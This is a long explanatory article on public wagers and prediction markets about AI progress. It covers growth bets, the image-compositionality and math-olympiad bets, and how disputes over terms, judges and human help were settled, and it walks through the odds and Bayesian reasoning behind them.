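The BEA revises its estimates as more data come in, so the bettors added a rule for close calls. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5% above the peak, they wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. A first estimate of 15.2% that became 14.8% in the third would not count. A first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet at once, even if the BEA later cut it to 14.9%. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is otherwise unclear, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the five have not chosen one.

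They also agreed to adjust the payments for changes in consumer prices from August 2026. If prices have risen by 25% when the fast-growth side wins, Ho will owe Albanie and Cohen $125,000 each. This protects the winners from inflation, but the money may still matter less to them if the boom has made them much richer.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity of his choice working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a forum discussion from the same month, contains an argument that such donations will do much less good after AI takes off. By then people may be dead or have lost control, or funding may be so plentiful that more of it makes little difference. Early settlement would get the money to the charity sooner, but only after the economy had grown explosively.

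The stakes are not held in escrow. The terms call the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so each bettor can keep their stake invested for the seven years until it is due. But if Albanie and Cohen win, they depend on Ho to pay them a total of $200,000. Each pair settles separately, so Moll would not have to pay what Ho owes.

### Why a deadline in 2033 matters for AGI by 2030

A forecaster who expects AGI between 2027 and 2030 might also expect it to transform the economy within about three years, which should make the growth bet look attractive. Ignoring the possibility of such growth without AGI, someone who gives a 60% chance to AGI by 2030 expects to break even if they think AGI would have a one-in-three chance of producing 15% growth by the end of 2033, since their overall chance of winning is then 20%. If they put AGI's chance of producing that growth at one in four, their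 overall chance of winning is 15%, and they should decline the bet.

Moll doubts explosive economic growth more than rapid AI progress. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They find 4–5% much more reasonable, though they say even this would be massive. Moll could therefore win the bet in 2034 even if AGI arrived in 2028.

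The bet's threshold is high even by the standards of people who model rapid change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. GDP growth reaches 15% a year only in the "extreme" one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If the population grew by 0.5% in the same year, growth per person would be about 14.4%, just too low for MacAskill's side to win. His side would still have three more years for growth to speed up.

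On Metaculus, 35 forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for average yearly growth in world GDP five years after AGI, with half of the forecast between 3.4% and 11.6%. This suggests that most of them do not expect AGI to bring 15% growth quickly, although a world average could hide one exceptional year in the United States.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that such disagreements may come from starting beliefs rather than beliefs about AI. Moll's position fits that explanation. Tabarrok, who posted the bet's terms in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), sided with Moll and thought neither side was bluffing.

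### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI would not seriously disrupt the American economy within three years. The winner would collect on 14 February 2029, according to the offer quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Kling's *AI and the Economy* reports that deBoer chose economic statistics because he thought terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

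DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. They include unemployment of no more than 18%, GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and a fall of no more than 35% in professional and business employment. He set wide limits to avoid losing because of a disaster unrelated to AI, and pointed out that one had pushed unemployment to about 15% a few years earlier.

Under deBoer's wide limits, some extraordinary economies would count as normal. GDP could grow by 10.5% a year for three years without breaking his GDP condition. But he would lose if output per hour of work rose by more than 20% over the three years, or about 6.3% a year. If AI raised productivity and GDP per person by 8% a year, deBoer would lose his bet as a skeptic, while Moll would win his.

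Alexander didn't accept the original date but offered to make the same bet for 2036. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that his median estimate for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects so large might take a few more years.

Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning under the original terms, and Kling gave him about 60%. Both figures depend partly on a loosely worded condition that no "occupational category" in the official statistics would lose half its jobs. DeBoer is fairly safe if a category means a broad group, such as all computer and mathematical jobs, but if it means a single occupation, he could lose just because AI replaced half of the country's interpreters and translators. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include the condition, since a small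 category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 without much effect on the rest of the economy.

A separate Manifold market priced this condition at 71%, the productivity condition at 78% and the GDP condition at 86%. If the three were independent, deBoer would have only about a 48% chance of meeting all three, before counting the other fourteen conditions. The higher overall price suggests traders expected several conditions to fail together, though the two markets may also have been inconsistent with each other.

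### Unemployment and productivity

Simpler economic bets can come true for reasons unrelated to AGI. In May 2025, Grilo made one with the forecaster David Manheim on US unemployment. If the monthly rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo will give $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to one that Grilo chooses.

Manheim breaks even if his chance of winning is one in three. He explained under *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) that he expected AI to progress quickly but was also pessimistic about American economic policy. He thought that if AI companies did badly, the stock market might crash and cause a recession. He could therefore win either because AI replaced workers or because investors lost faith in it.

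The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet with a much lower threshold. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the terms from Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private business, excluding farms, grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Marketplace (2025) reported growth of 2.7% in 2024, compared with an average of 1% to 1.5% since the early 2000s. The 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance. His winning would be little evidence of AGI, because a useful but limited technology could raise productivity enough.

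### Betting on an AI market crash

Skeptics can also bet on a dramatic event. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus describe a bet they made in 2025. Marcus, a trader and forecaster (not Gary Marcus), pays $25,000 if the AI market has crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt pays $5,000 if it has not. Both expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI in 2027 implied. Remmelt thought AI companies were spending too much on data centers to run products that were becoming interchangeable, while Marcus expected the products to keep improving and customers to keep paying for them.

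For Remmelt to win, at least two of these things must happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centers falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the end of 2026.

Remmelt breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. He first estimated it at about one in four, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. He later lowered his estimate to one in eight, an expected loss of $1,250, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving, but he kept to the bet. The trader had estimated Remmelt's chance at about 4%, mostly to account for events such as fraud at one of the companies. By December 2026, the companies' revenues were far above the limits, and Remmelt was almost certain to lose.

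Remmelt could still be right about the industry. He expected a crash by 2029, three years after the bet's deadline, and thought investment was more likely to collapse than subscriptions. He had suggested measuring investment, but the trader objected that interest rates or tariffs could push it down even if nothing was wrong with AI. They settled on revenue, which is easier to check but further from what Remmelt was predicting.

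### What official statistics leave out

DeBoer and Moll have good reason to rely on official statistics, because neither side of the growth bet can easily influence the BEA's figures and the judge doesn't have to decide whether a machine is intelligent. Brundage and Marcus, by contrast, still have to find people willing to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-caliber novel.

But the growth bet is a poor test of whether AGI has arrived, because statistics measure the consequences of AI. A system could do almost any mental work and still have little effect on GDP by 2033 if companies adopted it slowly, governments restricted it or physical work held back production. MacAskill's side would then lose. A win for his side would be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened, since the peak rule removes the most obvious false positive and few events unrelated to AI could plausibly raise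 output per person by 15% in a year.

Manheim worried that the government might stop collecting unemployment data for political reasons, and suggested that he and Grilo could then choose an arbiter or cancel the bet. Grilo preferred to use the official rate by default, even if it became unreliable, but was willing to follow Manheim's suggestion if they both agreed that the figure had changed significantly.

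Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to avoid these limits. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by Caplan, sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7.2% a year. MacAskill's side needs more than twice that rate, but for only one year.

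Caplan must judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If AI systems were building huge amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes, Caplan would have to count it even if official statistics left it out. This lets him and Karnofsky include changes that statisticians miss, but there may be no published figure to check Caplan's estimate against. Caplan acknowledges that the terms make him the judge in his own case.

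## How earlier AI bets were settled and disputed

Caplan may not have to rule on his bet with Karnofsky until the mid-2040s. Three AI bets from 2021 and 2022 have already finished, and people were arguing about each result before the deadline.

### Alexander and Vitor: five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw foxes, astronauts and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, it often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog that slightly better models would probably solve the problem. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution would take something close to full human intelligence, and offered to bet.

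Alexander explained in *My Bet* that he was relying on precedent. Gary Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 answered badly. Alexander gave nine of them to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reprints the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give five prompts to the best image model either could access, with Alexander choosing the model. It would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one picture was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the five prompts. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

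Alexander announced in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that he had won. Google had let him try its Imagen model, which refused to draw people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He counted three successes. One was a robot farmer with a little hat but no other farming equipment, which he accepted because he thought that asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw.

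After his readers objected, Surge AI, which pays people to label and assess AI output, asked ten workers to judge the pictures. Nine approved the best picture of a cat in a top hat. They split five to five over the llama, because some thought the bell on its tail was a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the red basketballs looked orange. When Surge also asked workers to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, none guessed that the robot was a farmer or that it was standing in a cathedral.

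Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the bet should continue. Alexander withdrew his claim. The table shows how the verdicts changed as the models improved.

| Prompt | Imagen, 2022: Alexander | Imagen, 2022: Surge | DALL-E 3, January 2024: Surge | Imagen 3, December 2024: Alexander | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025: Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
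| Oil painting: man in a factory, cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3D render: astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

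The January 2024 verdict surprised forecasters. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, by the end of 2023. The question resolved "no", and some prediction-market traders insulted Chen over the result. When Alexander wanted a ruling on Imagen 3 at the end of 2024, he couldn't reach Chen, so he let the bet continue.

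On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The colour of the basketball was in some doubt, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The allowance of ten pictures per prompt made the test easier than it sounds. A model that draws each scene correctly in only one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture in a set of ten, and about a 77% chance of managing this for three or more of the five prompts, which is enough to win. In September 2022 another Google model, PARTI, succeeded on two prompts, and would have succeeded on a third if Alexander had counted the eleventh picture. He later agreed that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he thought had got some scenes right by coincidence.

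Marcus accepted the result but disputed Alexander's conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them. He asked 4o for a new scene with five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and the model failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a longer prompt that 4o couldn't follow. Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

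### Christiano and Yudkowsky: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI would win gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest through 2025.

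Both men therefore expected AI to fail, and they staked no money. They were betting on whose probability was better, and Christiano measured the stakes in bits of "epistemic credit":

- if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means that a reader who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Yudkowsky would gain on average if the true chance of gold was above about 12%. Christiano first recommended that readers adjust their trust this way, then withdrew the advice because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

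Their wording left unclear whether an AI built after the last Olympiad, in July 2025, would count. Christiano had in mind the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest for AI systems, and required an AI built before the Olympiad it entered. Yudkowsky disliked the Grand Challenge's rule that developers must publish the AI's code before the first day, and said he would stand by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

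Manifold users traded about five million mana on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which resolves "yes" if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. The market's creator confirmed that it would still resolve "yes" if the two disagreed, though he would first wait for them to confer. Yudkowsky, who would win his own bet with Christiano if an AI succeeded, could therefore have settled the market as "yes" without Christiano's agreement.

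Early in 2025, a trader suggested giving OpenAI's o3-mini the problems from the 2024 Olympiad. If it scored gold and had not been trained on them, he thought Christiano and Yudkowsky should call the bet settled, "at least in spirit". Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the terms required an AI built before the contest, and o3-mini was not. Christiano agreed with Neyman and said he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad.

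Manifold had also opened a version of the market with cash prizes, but closed it. Someone replying to a puzzled trader there explained that the criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes.

Before the July contest, Christiano published the rules he would use to decide whether to concede:

- The AI has four and a half hours for each day's problems, and only complete solutions count.
- It may write many candidate proofs but must choose one itself.
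- A company may not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. It may divide its computers among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule picks the answer.
- People must not adjust the system after seeing the problems. Christiano would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week.
- A company may grade its own answers if the grades look defensible.

The limit on attempts matters most for a weak system. An AI with a 3% chance of gold on each attempt would have a 95% chance of at least one gold in a hundred attempts. Christiano did allow a hundred companies to make one attempt each, and any of them could win the bet for Yudkowsky.

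A few days after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Google announced the same score the following Monday. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request.

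The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with one another or with the students' results. A team leader could greatly improve students' results by giving them several days, rewriting the questions, offering hints or submitting only the best of six answers. The leader could also withdraw the team without telling anyone if nobody did well. Tao said he would not comment on companies' self-reported results unless the companies had disclosed their methods before the competition.

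Both results appear to meet Christiano's rules, based on the evidence the companies gave. Yudkowsky earned one bit under the agreed numbers. The probability on Manifold was 45% before the contest and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

He did not clearly win the wider disagreement, however. Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, and AI did not solve the hardest one. He had written in 2022 that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck made the contest uninformative, because AI could already solve problems as hard as the first five, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

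### The same gold, different payouts

Other traders bet on the same contest under different rules, and some who had correctly predicted a gold-medal score still lost.

| Market | What had to happen besides a gold-medal score | Result or last known price |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it | 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
| Manifold, public access | Outsiders could use the AI before the contest | Resolved "no" on 29 July 2025 |
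| Polymarket | One of two named competitions shows that an AI has won | "Yes" at a tenth of a cent |

Polymarket's contract on whether an AI would win gold at the math olympiad in 2025 attracted 929 traders and about $1 million. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the rule first says that the contract resolves "yes" if any AI wins gold, then names the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a separate prize contest, as the sources for the result. OpenAI and Google had used unpublished models, which the Grand Challenge's rules excluded. By the last trades, almost nobody expected "yes" to pay.

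Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar clause, which required verification by the Grand Challenge's committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. Polymarket reissued its contract for 2026 with the same two sources, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*.

The dispute in Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was about human help. Within days of the contest, researchers reported that Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems with the right prompts. When a trader asked why this didn't count, the market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He added, half-joking, that he could get any model to solve all six problems by putting the solutions in the prompt and asking the model to repeat them.

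Huang and Yang's later paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), appears to be a fuller version of this work. They had public models check and correct their own proofs. The procedure may be sound, but they tested it after the solutions were public, so a skeptic can suspect that the prompts contain some of the answer. Google had also given its model general tips on Olympiad problems, but such tips are less suspicious if the model gets them before anyone outside the contest has seen the questions.

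As a test, the creator offered to pay the "yes" traders twice what they had missed if someone found a prompt that won gold with one of the existing models in 2025 and the same prompt came close to gold on the 2026 problems.

### Barnett and Besiroglu: seven thresholds

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later bet against Litt, thought this was far too high. They listed seven achievements in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and bet that AI would reach no more than one.

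They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favour for one at the start of 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500, and therefore needed a 75% chance of winning to break even.

Barnett soon found that most of the thresholds were easier than he had thought.

| Threshold | What Barnett or his readers found |
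|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, the 57-subject exam | Guessing already scores 25%; an average above 80% may hide a weak subject |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | A wrong program can pass all the tests |
| Gold at the IMO, without the open-source rule | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard gold is |
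| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or one that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | If computing kept doubling every six months, AI labs would pass the threshold in time |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed without breakages | Barnett still thought this one was hard |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

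Barnett had trusted other people's descriptions of the MATH benchmark. In the summer of 2022, after Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on it, he downloaded the problems and found many that an ordinary calculation program could solve. He cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, and by November he expected to lose.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader said the model had met the MMLU threshold. Barnett replied that OpenAI had published only an average, while the terms required more than 80% in every subject. Another reader thought Barnett might lose because the British government planned to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett pointed out that the $1 billion had to be spent on a single training run, and a supercomputer could train many models.

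He was right about the terms on both points. In the same exchange, he said he was thinking of conceding because he didn't want to spend years dealing with people who declared victory too early. He conceded and paid on 16 March, less than a year into the bet and before AI had clearly passed even one threshold. He didn't ask Besiroglu to do the same, but Besiroglu conceded that December and also paid. One of the winners accepted the money but kept the option of returning it if progress was slow.

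The concessions came early but were correct. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the thresholds for MATH and the Olympiad, and passing two was enough to decide the bet. The robot and the Tesla had not passed theirs.

Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* resolves on the achievements named in the bet, including one involving dishwashers, so it continued to trade after both men had conceded. It had 17 traders and gave a probability of 8%.

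Another possible dispute never had to be settled. One person who offered to take the 2030 bet wanted to cancel it if the major labs deliberately slowed down. After OpenAI disclosed that it had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it, a reader asked whether this was a deliberate slowdown, and the person who had proposed the condition wasn't sure.

### Five kinds of dispute

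Most of these arguments fall into five groups:

- **Who runs the test.** Alexander ran the 2022 test himself and marked his own results generously. OpenAI ran and graded its own Olympiad attempt, which Christiano's rules allowed but Polymarket's did not.
- **Attempts and human help.** A bet needs a limit on tries and a rule about who picks the best one. It also needs a rule about prompts, because a person who knows the answer can put part of it in the question.
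- **Public access.** Alexander and Vitor allowed any model that somebody could get them into. The Grand Challenge required published code. The strongest models are often unreleased, so this condition can decide the result.
- **When a result counts as achieved.** An ability may exist months before anyone demonstrates it. Yudkowsky's wording covered abilities that existed by December 2025, while Christiano's covered only systems built before July.
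- **Letter against spirit.** In September 2022 Alexander thought Imagen had improved enough to deserve the win, but the terms demanded pictures that were correct in every detail. Barnett had the opposite problem. The letter of the terms still protected him when he decided that he had lost.

The table applies this list to bets and questions that were still open in December 2026.

| Bet or question | Clause most likely to cause trouble | Kind of dispute | Safeguards |
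|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and Marcus | "Little or no human involvement" in books, screenplays and discoveries | Human help | Both must approve the panel, but it has no members yet |
| Kapor and Kurzweil | A committee must organise a final session in 2029 | Who runs the test | Fixed procedure; neutral third member; judges don't know who is human |
| Metaculus, weak AGI | One system must pass four tests, which nobody has to run | Who runs the test | Neutral administrators and mostly numerical pass marks |
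| Metaculus, general AI | A developer's "confident credible statement" can be enough | Who runs the test | Neutral administrators; expert committee |
| Manifold, AGI before a given year | Moderators will look at the details only after dreev's market resolves "yes" | Letter against spirit | Moderators, but dreev has bet on "no" |
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI | OpenAI must announce that it "has created" AGI | When a result counts | Holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputes |
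| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | An early estimate of 15.6% growth wins even if the final figure is lower | When a result counts | Official statistics and a written rule for close calls |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | Caplan must judge world output "conceptually" | Letter against spirit | Caplan's reputation |
| Grilo and Colbourn | Colbourn must repay in 2028 but has given no security | None of the five; the risk is non-payment | A result that nobody can dispute |

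None of these clauses depends mainly on public access, but access could still matter in some. Brundage and Marcus ask what is technically feasible, so an unreleased model might count if its developer lets the panel test it. The developer might refuse, or agree only if its own staff run the tests. In that second case, the panel would face Tao's problem of judging a result without controlling the test conditions.

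### Which safeguards worked

A neutral evaluator helped most in Alexander's bet. Surge had no money on the result, used ten people instead of one, and published their reasons. Chen also expected AI to pass soon and offered to raise the stakes, so his company's verdict went against his expectations. But the bettors had no agreement with Surge, and Alexander was left without an evaluator when Chen stopped replying. Gwern was named in the terms from the start and was still available three years later.

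The Long Now Foundation is the closest thing Kapor and Kurzweil have to an arbiter, and Metaculus has its administrators. The growth bettors still have to choose an arbiter. Brundage and Marcus could remove much of the risk of a dispute by naming their panel now.

Fixing the prompts also worked, because nobody could later substitute an easier or harder picture, though Alexander and his critics still disagreed about whether an object was a bell. Marcus's objection shows the drawback of publishing the prompts years in advance, since developers can train on them.

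The Olympiad avoids this because its organisers write new problems every year but keep the format and the marking scheme. Brundage and Marcus's film task is similar because the film must be new to the AI. The panel could do the same for the other tasks by fixing the number of trials and the pass marks in advance, and choosing the briefs, games and programs only after developers have finished their models. Metaculus's weak AGI question, by contrast, includes a game from 1984 as one of its tests.

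A loser's willingness to concede can settle a bet when its other safeguards are weak. Barnett and Besiroglu paid without a ruling, as Litt did in 2026. All three had staked small sums and cared about their reputations as forecasters. Nobody can write that willingness into a contract, and it may fail when Ho faces a debt of $200,000 or Colbourn one of more than €20,000, though Colbourn has publicly promised to pay.

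Marcus's reaction to Alexander's bet suggests how he might respond if he loses to Brundage. He called the bet stupid and disputed almost everything Alexander inferred from it, but he plainly agreed that Alexander had won. Brundage could expect the same response, but he has an advantage over Alexander because Marcus has already agreed in writing what a win would show.

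## What each side stands to lose

Marcus risks a tenth as much money as Brundage, but he has conceded more in advance. He has agreed that if AI completes eight of the ten tasks, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage hasn't agreed to any conclusion if it completes fewer. Besides money, bettors risk the arguments they would have to give up and their reputation, meaning how far people will trust their next forecast. Litt lost $750 and abandoned his view of how quickly AI would learn to do research mathematics, but his reputation doesn't seem to have suffered.

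### Brundage's odds and the donation pledge

Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even, but Metaculus users gave him only 17% in January 2025. No later forecast of the bet appears to be public. The closest is a September 2025 price, listed beside the Manifold market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, that gave a 28% chance of an AI solving more than four of the tasks in 2025. Four is a much lower threshold than the bet's eight, but only a few months of the year remained, so the price is a poor guide to what traders expected by the end of 2027.

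If the Metaculus forecast of 17% was right, Brundage's expected loss was $16,260 (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000). To break even, he would have needed Marcus to stake about $98,000 instead of $2,000. Brundage may have been far more confident than the forecasters. He may also have accepted poor odds to test his views publicly, since he and Marcus wrote that they wanted to contribute to public discussion rather than make money.

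Both men have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result won't affect either man's finances, only who chooses where the $22,000 goes.

How much that matters depends on what each man thinks of the other's charity. Suppose Brundage believes that a dollar given to Marcus's choice does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing control of his $20,000 would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and gaining control of Marcus's $2,000 would be worth $400. If v is the relative value of the other man's charity:

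cost of losing = 20,000 × (1 − v)

gain from winning = 2,000 × (1 − v)

Brundage's break-even chance stays at 91% because both amounts shrink by the same proportion. If the two would have chosen the same charity, v is 1 and neither has money at stake.

### Losing early and losing late

A forecast that AI will do something by 2030 can come true at any time before then, but nobody can prove it false until the deadline passes. Skeptics can therefore lose a bet years before the deadline, while short-timeline forecasters usually lose only when it passes.

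Litt conceded in August 2026, with more than three years left on his bet. Victor Taelin's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025, by contrast, could not be proved wrong until that year ended. Earlier that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had already said that AGI would "more likely than not" arrive in 2026.

This difference in timing can distort a count of who has been right so far. Suppose 100 skeptics each bet against a different AI achievement happening within five years. The achievements are unrelated, and each has a 10% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. After two years, about 19 of them will have happened, and the skeptics will have lost every bet settled so far. By the end, about 41 will have happened, and the skeptics will have won the other 59 bets.

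Collections of short-term forecasts can make people who expect rapid AI progress look worse than they are. The forecasts about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* mostly overestimated AI, but the paper warns of a selection effect, because people who expect impressive progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future than people who expect an uneventful year.

Whoever bets that something will happen has the advantage of being able to win early, whatever they think of AI. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt, a critic of the AI industry, bet on a crash. A collapse in revenue could have won him the bet before the deadline, and he could not formally lose until the end of 2026.

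Brundage gets less from this advantage than most people who bet on early AGI, because he and Marcus don't yet have a panel to declare an early win. Without one, Brundage can win early only if Marcus concedes. Marcus can meanwhile keep publishing his own count of the tasks, and Brundage has no ruling to cite in response.

### How far one result should move an onlooker

Suppose Ines is trying to decide how much to trust two views of AI. The fast view gave Brundage a 90% chance of winning, and the slow view gave him 10%. Before the result, she thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. Bayes' rule tells her how to update:

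new odds on fast view = old odds × (chance of the result on the fast view / chance on the slow view)

Her old odds are 1 to 1. If Brundage wins, she multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 and gets 9 to 1, so she should be 90% confident in the fast view. If Marcus wins, her confidence should fall to 10%. Someone who started with only 20% confidence in the fast view would reach 69% after a win for Brundage, so two onlookers can still disagree after seeing the same result.

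The calculation assumes that the bet measures what Ines wants to know. Suppose she wants to know whether AGI, in the usual sense, will arrive by the end of 2027, and the chance is 90% on one view and 10% on the other. Brundage could still lose if AGI arrived but its books, screenplays and scientific discoveries were merely good.

Suppose an AI that has reached AGI still has a 40% chance of failing to pass eight tasks, and an AI below that level never passes eight. Marcus then has a 46% chance of winning on the fast view (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) and a 94% chance on the slow view (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4).

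| What Ines learns | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Her new confidence in the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus wins, and the criteria cannot misfire | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Marcus wins, and the criteria may have misfired | 46% | 94% | 33% |
| Marcus wins only because the criteria misfired | 36% | 4% | 90% |
| Brundage wins, and the criteria could have misfired | 54% | 6% | 90% |

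A win for Marcus now lowers her confidence to 33% instead of 10%. A win for Brundage is as strong evidence as before, because in this example the criteria can be too strict but not too lenient.

In the third row, the judges might report that AI passed seven tasks and failed only the book, the screenplay and the discovery. If Ines decides that this counts as AGI, she should trust the fast view more, even though Marcus won the bet. Someone who thinks AGI requires outstanding creative work would conclude from the same report that AI has not reached it.

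Real bettors rarely state their probabilities this clearly. If Marcus privately gave Brundage a 40% chance of winning, a Brundage win would embarrass Marcus less than if he had given 10%. With the 40% estimate, that win would raise Ines's confidence in the fast view to only 69%, leaving aside misfires.

A series of bets can be much stronger evidence than a single bet. If each result doubles the odds in favour of a view, ten independent results multiply them by 1,024. But when Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib (2017) that he had won 14 bets in a row, readers pointed out that a count of wins leaves out the odds. Someone who bets on long shots at favourable odds can lose most bets and still make money. One reader also thought 14 wins on a single subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects.

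Independent results are hard to find in bets on AGI. A single jump in AI's abilities could win several bets for the short-timeline side within a year, and a long stall could lose them all. Ten results linked in this way might deserve little more weight than two or three independent ones.

### People who stake nothing

On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would do digital work at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) interprets the forecast as covering coding, research, writing, legal work and design. Musk did not respond to Marcus's offer to bet $1 million against it, or to Marcus's 2024 offer.

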